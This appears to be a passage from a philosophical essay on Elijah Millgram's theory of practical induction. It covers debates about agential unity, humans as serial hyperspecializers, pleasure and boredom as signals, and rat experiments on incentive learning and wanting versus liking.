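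On Bratman's account, people can revise their policies, including the ones that govern their reasoning, by applying policies they already have. But the professor has no policy that would lead him to give up the rest. The example shows that the account leaves out some of the decisions in which people most need to think for themselves. It doesn't refute the account, because Bratman doesn't claim to cover every way of governing oneself.

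Philosophers who hear the example tend to suggest a policy that would have saved the professor. Millgram points out that even if each situation has a policy that suits it, it doesn't follow that a single policy suits them all. He adds that artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligent behaviour from systems of rules and eventually abandoned the approach. Even if there were a policy that covered everything, most people would not have adopted it.

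A defender of Bratman could say that the professor only needs to adopt a new policy, as the editor did. But he would have to choose one, and Millgram had argued in *Practical Induction* that people can't live by a plan with any real content if they chose it without drawing on experience of the circumstances it covers. This seems too strong. Novices enter monasteries and live for fifty years by a rule they accepted before they knew what it would be like. Millgram could reply that they are relying on the testimony of earlier monks. The editor has no such testimony, because nobody has run a newspaper website before her, but with enough stubbornness she too could keep to an untested rule for years.

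The editor would have difficulty saying why she should keep to her rule. Millgram compares policies that people adopt only for convenience to resolutions at department meetings, which members follow without believing that the reasons they name are really reasons. If the editor's rule is like that, a bad month gives her no grounds for changing it unless she can learn from that month that the rule was bad. Commitment can supply connecting judgements, so step 4 is false as stated. A more defensible claim is that people need experience to tell whether the connecting judgements they have adopted are any good.

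Millgram gives an example from his own teaching. His students usually arrive believing that the way to study a past philosopher is to reconstruct a theory from the texts. He presents several such readings of Nietzsche, and after each one the students vote on whether a scholar offering it today would be worth their attention. After a few rounds they generalise from their votes and conclude, without having had any policy that required them to reconsider, that such readings aren't worth their time, at least for Nietzsche.

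### Identification and principle

Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher of action, explained unity in terms of which desires a person identifies with. In his early work, people identify with a desire if they want to act on it. The editor may enjoy beating her rivals but wish she didn't care about it. She can then disown the desire to beat them, and it no longer competes with her other desires. Disowning a desire doesn't help her choose between accuracy and speed, because she identifies with both.

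Frankfurt's view also leads to a regress, since a person can ask whether she identifies with the desire to act on a desire. He later suggested that these questions can stop when she is satisfied, that is, not disposed to change her attitudes. Millgram recalls the Romantic worry that people whose attitudes never conflict can't mature. Satisfaction would not have helped the professor, who needed to be dissatisfied with nearly everything that had guided him.

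Korsgaard compares a person to a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks an action belongs to the person as a whole only if it results from a kind of constitution, which contains procedures for deciding what to do. She argues that these procedures must include a version of Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle without defeating its purpose.

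Korsgaard's test has an advantage over plans, because people can apply it to a principle that nobody has thought of before. On her first day at the website, the editor can rule out inventing stories to attract readers, because nobody would believe the news if every editor did this. But "publish now and correct later" and "wait for a second source" both seem to pass. Korsgaard could say that the editor is free to choose either, but then the editor has to commit herself without learning which is better, as in Bratman's solution.

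### How much unity do people need?

Sarah Buss (1999), in a review also titled *Practical Induction*, praised the book for making readers rethink many of their assumptions about agency. In his last chapter, Millgram considers doubts about one such assumption, that people are unified at all. According to Buckareff, Millgram thinks scepticism about unity over time may be worth taking seriously, but scepticism about unity at a single time is less likely to be.

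Unity over time is more doubtful than unity at a single moment. The editor will fail if she tries to publish a story and withhold it at the same time, but if she prefers speed in March and caution in September, she may just have changed her mind. Even at a single moment, it is not clear how much unity she needs, because she has only one body and will do one thing or the other whether or not she has weighed her concerns.

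This points to a gap between steps 1 and 2. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) describes a common complaint about philosophers such as Korsgaard who derive standards for action from the nature of agency. Critics say they start with a minimal kind of agency that nobody can avoid and then rely on a more demanding kind that people could do without. The same complaint applies to Millgram. Whoever asks "What should I do?" may assume that someone can act on the answer, but a person who decides by tossing coins can do that. Step 2 requires someone who reconciles her concerns with one another.

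Millgram could reply that people who toss a coin have stopped asking what they *should* do. This is partly right, because answering that question takes reasons, and reasons can conflict. But the agent needs only enough unity to deal with the question at hand. The editor has to weigh the concerns that bear on tonight's story, but she doesn't need a view about how they fit into the rest of her life.

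The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Korsgaard's comparison of an agent to a state to raise a similar doubt. During the Second World War, the American government rationed goods and managed much of industry. In peacetime, liberals prefer to leave most economic activity to markets, where firms compete and the state only sets the rules. Perhaps people can also let their concerns compete most of the time. If the editor works on the website during the week and sings in a choir on Sundays, she may never need to decide how journalism bears on music. She will need to if a concert falls on election night, but an occasional conflict like this hardly requires her to have a unified outlook all year.

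Vogler is even less sympathetic to the demand for unity. She thinks that only means-end reasons, broadly understood, bind everyone, and that theories on which every action must express some large conception of the good take something like paranoia as their model of rationality.

Millgram no longer treats unity across a whole life even as an ideal. In *Segmented Agency*, which draws on his later account of human specialisation, he argues that plans and policies can hold a stretch of someone's life together but don't normally connect one stretch to the next. When people move from one stretch to another, their old and new attitudes may conflict for a while, which he thinks is often a sign that they are coping well. He also thinks they can still govern themselves during the change by responding to how things are going, though he admits he has no worked-out account of this. So he still holds that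 people learn what matters from experience, but he has given up much of the unity that was supposed to show that they need to learn this way. Others still give unity over time an important place. *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero 2022) treats it as something agents can aspire to, and argues that merely continuing to exist does not produce it.

There may not even be one kind of agency for people to unify. In a 2010 essay that Walden discusses, Millgram suggested that actions are like games, which share no feature that makes them all games. He also compared theories of action to styles of computer programming. Programmers invent new styles and choose among them for their benefits, so it would be silly to argue about which one is metaphysically necessary, and he thinks we should approach the structure of action in the same way. Walden replies that the failure of existing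 accounts of agency doesn't show that every account will fail. We can be fairly confident that games have no hidden common nature because people invented them, but whether the same is true of agency is the question in dispute. He thinks agency is more like art, whose nature people continually contest.

In *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, Mosdell (2012) argues that no single model can represent everything about rational agency, because every model distorts something. A plastic model of the blood vessels shows where they run but not what they are made of. True theories remain true when combined, but models with different distortions may not fit together. If Mosdell is right, a model of the editor as a planner and a model of her as a learner could both be useful even if they don't fit into one larger account. The disunity might lie only in our descriptions of the editor, but it would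 still make arguments from what agency as such requires riskier. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) raises a related doubt about the common practice of understanding real people as imperfect versions of an ideal agent.

### If unity is optional

If people can do without unity, the argument proves only that those who want it need to learn from experience. Anyone who hopes to unify her concerns well in unfamiliar circumstances has to find out how they bear on one another. An instrumentalist can accept this, because most people want their lives to be unified, and practical induction would be a means to that existing end.

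But this concession still leaves the instrumentalist with a problem. The editor's wish for unity gives her a reason to adopt some rule about speed and accuracy, much as the woman with the saucers had a reason to take her pill. But almost any consistent rule would satisfy that wish, not just the one she drew from the bridge, the burst pipe and the arrested man. If she adopts that rule because of how those mornings went, she is treating them as evidence of what is worth doing. Her wish for unity can't make them evidence, and if they are evidence, they would be evidence even for someone who didn't care about unity.

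## 2004 to 2015: Humans as a species that keeps changing occupation

To learn from her mornings at the website what is worth doing, the editor needs some way of registering how they went. Millgram took this up in his 2004 paper "On Being Bored Out of Your Mind", and over the next decade developed it into an account of what kind of animal people are. He argued that people move into occupations for which nothing could have prepared them, and so have to work out their ends as they go. This argument starts from how people live, while the 1997 argument from unity starts from what a deliberator must assume about herself, so the later argument might succeed even if the earlier one fails.

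### The bird, the farmer and the banker

Millgram (2009), in *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers*, describes human beings as both weedy and specialised. A weedy species, such as mint, spreads through many environments without fitting any of them closely. A specialised species often dies out with the environment it fits, as the spotted owl vanishes when loggers cut down the forests of the Pacific Northwest. Humans move between ecological niches, which for them are usually jobs or social roles, but fit closely into each because they adapt their behaviour rather than their bodies.

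Millgram explains what is unusual about this by comparing three creatures. One is the migrating bird, whose built-in urges suit its yearly route just as its long legs suit the marsh where it winters.

Another is an imaginary creature he calls Piltdown Man, after a supposed human ancestor that turned out to be a hoax. Piltdown Man starts life with access to a library of ways of living. He becomes a fisherman on the coast, a yak herder in the mountains, or a farmer on the plains. He adopts one way of living, including its goals, and keeps it until he dies. If his fields turn to desert, his children can become merchants but he can't. The library is also limited to ways of living that have been around for a long time, since only slow selection could have produced it.

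The remaining creature can replace its goals during its lifetime and work out goals for a niche that has only just appeared. Millgram calls it a serial hyperspecializer and thinks that people come close to being one. Lumsden and Ulatowski's *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment* quotes a real example from his 2015 book, of someone who started as a dancer, then worked for an architecture firm that specialised in theatres, then joined an IT department, and ended up as vice-president of a bank.

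Millgram accepts instrumentalism as a good theory of rationality for Piltdown Man, who only has to find means to the goals he was given. His case that it doesn't suit people goes roughly like this:

1. People keep taking up activities that are new, such as breeding cattle by sending frozen embryos through the post.
2. Neither evolution nor a slow-changing tradition can have supplied goals for a new activity.
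3. So the people who take it up have to work out goals for themselves.
4. Reasoning about means can't produce these goals, because it needs goals to start from.
5. So people must have some other way of reasoning about what to pursue.

An instrumentalist will object to the move from step 2 to step 3. The cattle breeder may only have found a new way to make a living, which is what farmers have always wanted. New occupations show that people learn new behaviour, but not new ends. The argument is more convincing for occupations whose standards go beyond earning a living. The dancer had to learn what made a performance good, and she wouldn't have learned that just from wanting to earn a living.

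### What a newcomer can go by

Someone who enters a new niche has to explore before she can set sensible standards for it, by trying things and seeing how well they go. But she doesn't yet have the standards she needs to judge how well they go. Millgram concludes that a serial hyperspecializer needs rough signals that work in any niche, and he points out that people have them.

Pleasure is one, and he proposes that it indicates how fast a person's welfare is changing rather than how high it is. The table illustrates this with a woman who changes jobs, using invented scores out of 100 for how well her life is going.

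| Month | What happens | How well life is going | Change | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Her old job goes on as usual | 40 | 0 | Nothing much |
| February | She starts a job that suits her | 60 | +20 | Elated |
| March | She gets better at it | 65 | +5 | Pleased |
| April | The new job goes on as usual | 65 | 0 | Nothing much |
| May | She loses her flat | 50 | −15 | Miserable |
| June | She gets used to a friend's spare room | 50 | 0 | Nothing much |

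In April she is much better off than in January but feels the same. In May she is still better off than in January but feels far worse. So her feelings are a poor guide to how well her life is going overall, but a good guide to which events made a difference. They also help her adjust her goals, since disappointment leads people to aim lower and elation leads them to try something harder.

The table also suggests why Millgram thinks pleasure is a poor goal. If her feelings exactly matched the changes in her score, they would add up to 10 over the six months, which is her final score minus her starting score. Thirty more years at 65 would have added nothing to the total. A hedonist can reply that contentment doesn't fade to zero.

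This account explains the experienced nurse's case better than *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* did. She no longer feels a thrill when a patient goes home well, but on the new account this needn't count against her work, because the work has stayed as good as it was. But on this account Michelle's thrill at reviving the office tree is weaker evidence, since it may show only that her week had improved, not that looking after trees would be worth doing for years.

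Interest and boredom are signals of another kind. A newcomer can't attend to everything, and interest draws her attention to what is likely to be worth exploring. Philosophy teachers can also sometimes train students to find the right problems interesting, which Millgram finds astonishing because no one's survival in the Stone Age depended on such problems. He relies on examples like this rather than on the experimental work on interest. But philosophy teachers already have some idea of which problems are worth pursuing. When the editor started her website, nobody could have trained her interest in this way, so she had to find out for herself whether what interested her was worth pursuing.

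Frustration suggests that a person is getting nowhere and should leave the activity, while elation that everything is coming together suggests that she is competent and should carry on. Frustration and boredom don't always occur together. A clerk may do his job perfectly and be bored by it, and a beginner on the violin may be fascinated but deeply frustrated.

A beginner who simply obeys these signals may quit too soon. Callard translated thousands of pages before she could see what was good about Classics, and frustration might have driven her out in the first month. Millgram says that an intelligent creature looks for patterns in its signals before acting on them, which is practical induction. He also concedes that parents have to override their signals, because raising children is often tedious and frustrating. He thinks people need a long childhood to learn how to adapt, so his serial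 hyperspecializers can exist only if some of them ignore boredom for years, but he gives no general account of when they should.

### Do the signals serve a fixed goal?

An instrumentalist can accept all these signals and argue that they serve a fixed end. If pleasure means that a person's welfare is improving, then perhaps welfare is her one fixed end, and pleasure helps her find the means to it. More specific candidates include health, survival and having children. Millgram replies by generalising from health, which has to fit both the office worker and the photographer after their mastectomies. A goal general enough to fit every niche has too little content to show whether someone is succeeding in any one of them, while a goal with enough content to show this won't fit every niche, and experience can turn people against it. He concludes that no fixed goal can explain what the signals are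 for.

Survival is a harder case for his argument. Being alive is the same thing for a dancer and a banker, so the goal is both definite and general. It doesn't help with most decisions, since neither dancing nor banking is likely to kill anyone. But when it does apply, such as when the editor considers sending a reporter to a war, nobody needs to make it more specific first.

The argument about survival therefore depends on whether people can learn from experience that their own survival doesn't much matter to them. Millgram thinks they can, and that they can learn the same about having descendants. A story he tells for another purpose in *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor* could serve as an example. The American novelist James Jones, who fought in the Pacific in the Second World War, described how the soldiers in his unit became convinced that they would not survive and that this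 didn't much matter. They may have learned something about what was important. But exhausted men who expect to die could also stop caring about survival without learning anything, and an instrumentalist will say that this is what happened. By itself, the dilemma therefore shows only that fixed goals leave most choices within an occupation open, and doesn't rule out such goals.

Another version of the objection appeals to evolution. Natural selection produced pleasure and boredom because they helped our ancestors to have children, so perhaps that is what they are for. Millgram answers that how something arose and what it is good for are separate questions; eyes, for example, are good for seeing, whatever their history. He also doubts that evolution selected for the ability to change occupations, since early human societies probably had too few occupations for it to be useful. He thinks the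 ability is a lucky by-product.

This answer weakens one reason for trusting the signals. Boredom and interest would probably be fairly good at guiding people through unfamiliar occupations if evolution had shaped them to do so. If they only happen to be useful for this, they may often mislead people. A slot machine, for example, can hold someone's interest for years. Millgram accepts that the signals can be wrong, but he can't appeal to their evolutionary history to show that they are usually reliable.

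Millgram also leaves open what makes a signal correct. In *Segmented Agency*, he calls these signals practical observations but denies that people perceive values hovering over physical things. He says he worded *Practical Induction* carefully to avoid that commitment. This helps keep his view compatible with several accounts of value, but an instrumentalist can still say that the signals reflect only a person's own likes and dislikes.

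### Values with no common scale

In 1997 Millgram emphasised judgements that connect a person's concerns, but in the later papers he expects people to have concerns that no such judgement connects. He describes someone who divides her time between medical journalism, avant-garde art installations, and a house in a small town. Journalists rank their clients, artists rank exhibitions, and homeowners care about the value of the house and the goodwill of the neighbours. None of these standards can settle whether an installation for the city is a step up from an article for a trade journal.

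Many philosophers think it threatens rationality if nothing measures two values on the same scale, because a person who must choose between them seems able only to freeze or pick at random. Millgram replies that she can divide her time without comparing them. If the installations are going badly and the journalism is going well, she can do fewer installations and more journalism. In a passage later quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, he describes such incomparability as normal for a person who is deliberating successfully.

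Moving her Tuesdays from art to journalism doesn't commit her to thinking that journalism is worth more than art, only that more of her time should go there for now, so frustration has not become the common scale. The claim that pleasure responds to change raises a more serious difficulty. If she has been an excellent journalist for years, her journalism will produce no particular feeling, while a clumsy installation slightly better than her last one will delight her. If she simply followed the feeling, she would neglect what she does best.

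Millgram also uses the example of money to argue that some choices can't rely on a common scale. When a country replaces gold coins with paper notes, the government can't justify the change by showing that people will have more gold coins, or more notes, than before, because it is choosing which unit to count in. Similarly, a dancer who becomes a banker can't justify the move entirely by the standards of dance or entirely by those of banking. An instrumentalist could reply that the dancer uses a deeper standard, such as happiness, but that standard would help her choose only if it were more than a dummy goal.

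### Is a good design a rational one?

Millgram himself raises the objection that people could be well designed for learning new ends and still not be reasoning when they do it. People overestimate their looks, intelligence and driving, and they benefit from it, since accurate self-assessment seems to go with depression. But these benefits don't make it rational for someone to believe they are an unusually good driver.

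He accepts the point. He says that showing practical induction is rational requires an argument from the point of view of someone deliberating, and he refers readers to *Practical Induction* for it. So the design argument can't replace the argument from unity. It can show that practical induction would be useful to creatures like us, but not that the conclusions people draw are justified.

He also denies inferring what people should do from what they are. He compares himself to someone who notices that a man repairing a bicycle is reading a toaster manual. Pointing this out would be helpful, but the man may have good reason to ignore the advice, for instance if he only wants a doorstop. Likewise, people can choose whether to become better at changing occupations or to live more like Piltdown Man.

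Millgram thinks people should choose between the strategies by looking at how each has worked out. When electronic calculators replaced slide rules, he says, some of the people who had made slide rules learned to do something else, and the others had dead-end lives. But judging from past results which way of living is better is a practical induction, so this argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that practical induction is legitimate. Millgram answers that anyone who seriously considers the choice can already reason this way, since a real Piltdown Man would never ask. That shows only that people reason this way, which the doubter can accept while still doubting that they should.

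### When changing occupation doesn't pay

Millgram concedes that the strategy doesn't work everywhere. A very poor or war-torn society may have few niches to move into. In a rich society, only some people may need to be flexible. A shop assistant may be able to keep the same job for life because others keep founding new industries. People also become less adaptable with age, and some skills, such as mathematics, seem to require an early start.

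In *Resisting the great endarkenment*, Douglas (2018) doubts that most people ever change what they specialise in. Few academics do, since a dissertation tends to fix a scholar's research for years and tenure is hard to give up. Coal miners often resist retraining because it would mean changing who they are. Douglas admits that good figures are hard to find, because most statistics record changes of job, even when someone does the same work at a new company, as a programmer might.

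Lumsden and Ulatowski report that Millgram thinks people make only a few such moves in a lifetime, because the moves have serious drawbacks. He can also say that an ability may be important even if people rarely use it. He notes that the human body can break down its own muscle for energy during a famine, but a good life needn't include a famine. He adds that nearly everyone goes through some changes of this kind when they start school, leave it, and take a first job, and that a six-year-old's goals would be of little use at any later stage.

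These replies are reasonable, but they limit what the design argument can show. A child who starts school, or a graduate who joins a bank, can adopt standards from the people already there. Millgram allows for this, since his serial hyperspecializers use ready-made standards when they are available. Pioneers like the editor most clearly have to work out ends for themselves, but there are few of them. Others need practical induction mainly to judge whether the standards they have adopted are any good, or whether the life that goes with those standards suits them.

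### One person, several agents

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram works out what this implies for unity. He compares the plans and policies that hold one stretch of a life together to a spine. A person who changes occupation has roughly one spine for each stretch, but none that runs through her whole life.

Millgram argues that people can be wrong "all the way down", meaning wrong even about what would be a good reason to change their minds. One of his examples is communists who outlived the relevance of communism. An ideology usually comes with ways of dismissing the case against it, so someone who applies it faithfully won't discover that its time has passed. To give it up, she has to respond to something the ideology doesn't count as a reason. Millgram compares this to a scientific revolution, in which scientists abandon the standards that used to define good work. If abandoning those standards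 couldn't be rational, it would be hard to see why anyone should admire Einstein for doing so.

Bratman replied in 2014 that people facing a change they could not have foreseen would normally rely on methodological policies, which are general policies about how to reconsider their more specific ones. Millgram's answer resembles his dilemma for fixed goals. A policy such as "in an emergency, stop, look and listen" gives some guidance, but stopping is the wrong response to some emergencies, and people don't recognise every emergency as one. A policy general enough to cover everything would give no guidance. This is a good reply to the claim that policies are enough, but they may still be useful, since someone who makes a habit of questioning her assumptions may notice sooner that those assumptions have stopped working.

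Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *One Self per Customer?*, agree that people are less unified than philosophers assume but think that Millgram separates the periods of a life too sharply. They prefer to describe a person as several narrative threads that run side by side. A man might be a doting father at breakfast, an irritable commuter at half past eight and a skilful entrepreneur by nine. He normally switches between these threads smoothly and without noticing, and in each he has some awareness of the others. Radical breaks are uncommon, and if the periods of a life were unconnected, it would be hard to explain how people choose to move between them.

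Millgram can accept much of this, since he allows that people often partly occupy more than one niche. He also compares a life with a radical break in it to that of a butterfly, which is the same animal as the caterpillar it used to be, although little about it has stayed the same, because such animals naturally change in this way. Similarly, the banker may be the same person as the dancer even if she has dropped the dancer's goals and forgotten most of her old life, as long as she made the change through the kind of reasoning suited to it. Moving on can then be good for her earlier self, who was bored.

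In Millgram's 1997 account, people needed practical induction to stay unified. In his later account, plans and policies can do much to keep them unified within a settled occupation. People most need to learn new ends when they are leaving an occupation, and Millgram no longer expects them to be unified then. So the argument from unity gives practical induction the least support when people need it most. The design argument can't make up for this because it relies on the argument from unity to show that practical induction is rational.

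### Learning from people one can't understand

Millgram's more recent work is about how specialisation affects people who depend on one another. Specialists learn vocabularies and standards that outsiders don't share, and in the interview he calls them "logical aliens" to one another. This makes it harder to learn from other people's testimony what is worthwhile. If a banker tells the dancer that structuring loans is deeply satisfying, she may not understand what he finds satisfying about it, and so may be unable to tell whether it would satisfy her.

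Douglas thinks this is too pessimistic, and that we should expect experts to explain their judgements to outsiders when results alone don't show whether they are right. Millgram replies in *Are you Serious?* (2018) that some experts are good at their work and bad at explaining it. He once had lunch with a painter whose pictures were full of philosophical intelligence but who was remarkably inarticulate about them. The painter thought in images, so it was unfair to demand arguments. But the dancer doesn't need the banker to justify his profession. If he can describe an ordinary Tuesday and which parts of it he looks forward to, she can compare that with her own experience.

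Millgram (2026) returns to a form of unity in *A Life Hack with a Future*, a draft book that treats the self as a device people use to manage their thinking. If one person believes that a restaurant devoted to local food can't be a chain and another believes that it can, they merely disagree, but someone who believes both is inconsistent and has to look into it, and she may come up with a new kind of restaurant. The self marks out which beliefs have to be consistent, and it is worth having because trying to make them consistent leads people to discover things. Millgram worries that specialisation is making this device work less well, since people now leave so much of their thinking and evaluating to others. The draft is mostly about belief and leaves to a sequel most questions about how people should deal with conflicts among their ends.

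## Since 1992: Experiments on how animals and people come to value new things

Millgram's evidence that people learn what is worth wanting consists mostly of stories, and an instrumentalist can usually retell a story so that the person had the end all along. Experimenters can control what an animal has tasted and how hungry it is, so they can at least find out which experiences change what it will work for.

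### Pressing a lever on a full stomach

In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the pellets once before while full. Balleine then let some of the rats eat as much as they liked and gave them the lever again, but without pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new by eating. Among these full rats, only those that had already eaten the pellets while full pressed less, as Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson report in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992). The others pressed as often as hungry rats.

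*Animal emotion* describes the same effect in the other direction, in rats that Balleine trained when they were full and tested when they were hungry. Hunger made them press more only if they had eaten the food while hungry before. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn how much a food is worth to it in a given state by eating it in that state.

Lopez and his colleagues looked for the same effect with thirst. They used 32 rats, half of which worked for a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate drink and half for sugar water with quinine. All the rats were thirsty when they learned to press the lever, but half had first tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty. The table gives lever presses in a test without any drink, as a percentage of presses in the last training session.

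| First tasted the drink when | Tested when | Presses (% of last training session) |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

The rats in the second row had plenty of water but worked as hard as ever. Each group had only eight rats, and the differences among the last three groups could be due to chance, but the first group pressed reliably less than the rest. When the lever produced drinks again, the two groups that weren't thirsty pressed less than the thirsty groups, relative to their training.

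In another experiment, 36 rats learned to get one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. Each rat had tasted one of the drinks when it wasn't thirsty. In the test, when no rat was thirsty, they performed the action that had produced that drink less often. So they had learned something about that particular drink, and hadn't just become less active.

These rats knew how to get the drink and were not short of water, but they had to drink it in that state to learn that it was worth less to them. Michelle similarly had to look after a tree to learn that doing so was worthwhile. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, explain incentive learning in a way that fits Millgram's view. They think that an animal has an emotional response when it eats something, that it learns to connect the food with this response,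 and that the connection gives the food its value as a goal. They report similar results for warmth, sex and drugs.

An instrumentalist would say that the rats learned a fact about means. On this view, they had always wanted drinks that satisfy them, and they discovered that this one satisfies them less when they aren't thirsty, much as the woman who likes stout finds out about a new brand. Both descriptions predict the same lever presses, so we can't tell from the presses which is right.

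Burton and Balleine cite a 2002 study by Changizi and colleagues in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten before while hungry. Thirsty pups had to learn about water in the same way. The instrumentalist therefore can't assume that rats are born wanting food when hungry, and needs a more basic end, such as keeping the body's temperature, water content and the like within certain limits. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses theories on which all reward derives from this need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the appetite for salt in this way, with a single drive that grows as the body gets further from its proper balance.

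This is a better candidate for a fixed end than happiness, because a physiologist can measure how much water or salt a body lacks. It may well be the only end a caged rat needs, but it doesn't explain much about why someone would stay up to argue with a newspaper's readers.

### The lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats can also come to want something without having had a good experience of it. From time to time, each of 12 rats saw a metal lever come out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 squirts of each kind, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed against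 the opposite wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that make the body react as if it were badly short of salt. The rats had never been in that state before. The next day the salt lever came out again, without any salt water. The rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, though pressing had never done anything. Their behaviour towards the other levers didn't change. When their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

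The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, so they can't have learned from experience that it was worth having. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that animals have to enjoy a thing before they want it. But the situation wasn't new for rats as a species. Wild animals often run short of salt, and evolution has had plenty of time to prepare them for that, as it prepared Millgram's migrating bird for the winter, whereas it could not have prepared people for website comments.

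The result is still puzzling, because earlier experimenters had found that rats short of salt would not work for it until they had tasted it again in their new state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, had already proposed two processes. Cues that an animal associates with food or drink affect it according to its present needs, even if it has never had the food or drink in that state. But when the animal acts to get something, it relies on the value it has learned to give that thing, and it has to learn a new value by experience. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that in the first process the lever may remind the rat of the taste of salt, and the state of its body then determines whether that taste is attractive. A rat deciding whether to work for salt may instead rely on its memories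 of how much it liked salt, which are all bad.

Delay may matter too. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* points out that the salt water arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall, whereas in the experiments on incentive learning the rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and open a flap. Balleine noticed in 1992 that full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry kept pressing the lever but rarely went on to open the flap. They seem to have discovered they were full only when they were about to eat.

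The same essay retells a story of Anthony Dickinson's about a holiday in Sicily. One afternoon he ate some watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had based his plan on what watermelon was worth to him the day before, and he had to go near it again to find out that its value had changed.

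### Wanting without liking

Berridge has argued for many years that wanting and liking are different processes. He measures liking in rats by their reactions to tastes. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws at something sweet, and gape at something disgusting. By wanting he means the pull of a reward or of a cue for it, like the pull of the salt lever. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) adds learning as a third component. Berridge and Robinson argue in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems that use the chemical dopamine, while liking depends on smaller and more fragile ones that don't need it. They think addiction greatly strengthens wanting, which would explain how addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

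The details are less settled for salt than for drugs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main brain areas involved in wanting, did not change animals' appetite for salt. Something other than dopamine in that area must be able to make an animal want salt.

The rats in the salt experiment showed signs of liking as well as wanting. Over 80% of them made the faces that go with liking while the lever was out, before they tasted the salt water again, and when they did taste it, they liked it far more than they ever had. So they wanted the salt without having liked it in the past, but they seem to have begun to like the idea of it at about the same time as they began to want it.

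Millgram's view of pleasure fits this evidence fairly well. He needs pleasure to be a way of finding out whether something is worth pursuing, but other things can also make animals pursue it. In the incentive learning experiments, the rats changed what they worked for after finding out how much they liked it. Berridge's wanting is more like the craving for saucers that a pill might produce, because it can move an animal to pursue something in which it has found nothing good. But people don't feel wanting and liking as two separate forces, and someone who is strongly drawn to a new job may not be able to tell which one is drawing them. Pat's enthusiasm at the start of each waitressing job could have been wanting with very little liking.

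The experiments count more heavily against the rival view that enjoying a taste is wanting it while one has it. If a drug can increase wanting without changing liking, the two can't be the same. A philosopher like Heathwood could answer that Berridge's wanting is only one kind of desire, and that a rat licking its paws wants the taste to continue in another sense of "want". That may be right, but he would then have to explain this other kind of wanting without mentioning pleasure.

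### Making a rat sick of sugar

Neither kind of experiment shows that an animal has acquired a new end, because in each the animal may only want what its body needs. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, looks for experiments that do. He counts something as an end if it is valuable to the animal in itself, and he thinks the best test is to spoil whatever it might be a means to. His main example is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues:

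1. Rats see a light and then get sugar water, many times over.
2. The experimenters give them sugar water together with a chemical that makes them sick, so that they no longer want it.
3. The rats get a lever that turns on the light but produces no sugar water.
4. They press it anyway.

If the light had mattered to the rats only as a sign of sugar, they should have stopped caring about it. Habit can't explain why they pressed the lever, since the lever was new. Rigoli concludes that the light had become an end.

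The test depends on the rats knowing that the sugar was spoiled. Burton and Balleine report that after such an illness, rats often have to taste the food again before they stop working for it, just as Dickinson had to go back to the watermelon. If Parkinson's rats got sick only once and never tasted sugar again, they may have pressed for the light because they still thought sugar was good. Repeating the pairing of sugar and sickness several times would remove this doubt.

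An experimenter could test MacIntyre's chess player in a similar way. Suppose she eats so much candy that it disgusts her, and the next day she asks for a game. She is no longer playing for candy. She could still be playing for the attention, so the experimenter would have to make that unappealing too.

Even if the light did become an end for the rats, it is a poor example of the benefits of learning new ends, because they got nothing from it and never would. Rigoli suggests that this kind of learning is useful because it saves thought. An animal that cares about the usual signs of food doesn't have to work out every time how they lead to food. But it will sometimes go on caring about a sign that no longer predicts food, as a miser cares about money for its own sake.

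Children can pick up ends from each other. In a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek that Rigoli describes, children aged three to five did a task and got a small plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs didn't make them do any better. Then they watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what those children were doing to earn them. After that, they worked harder for discs. Nobody had ever given them anything in exchange for a disc, so Rigoli thinks they wanted the discs for their own sake.

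Another possible explanation is that the children wanted to have what the others had. Rigoli discusses similar motives for other kinds of imitation, where a child may take up a friend's game to be closer to the friend. To rule out this explanation for the discs, an experimenter could test whether children still want them when they are alone and no one will ever know how many they have.

### How a passing interest lasts

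Nobody can control an adult's life so closely, and most of the research on people's interests relies on what they say about them. In an especially influential model published in 2006, Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger describe how a subject first catches a person's attention, then holds it for a while with help from teachers or friends, then draws her back by choice, and finally becomes a lasting interest that she pursues through difficulty. The model fits Callard's years with Classics well. It describes the stages of a change of ends, but someone who had been brainwashed into loving Classics might go through them too.

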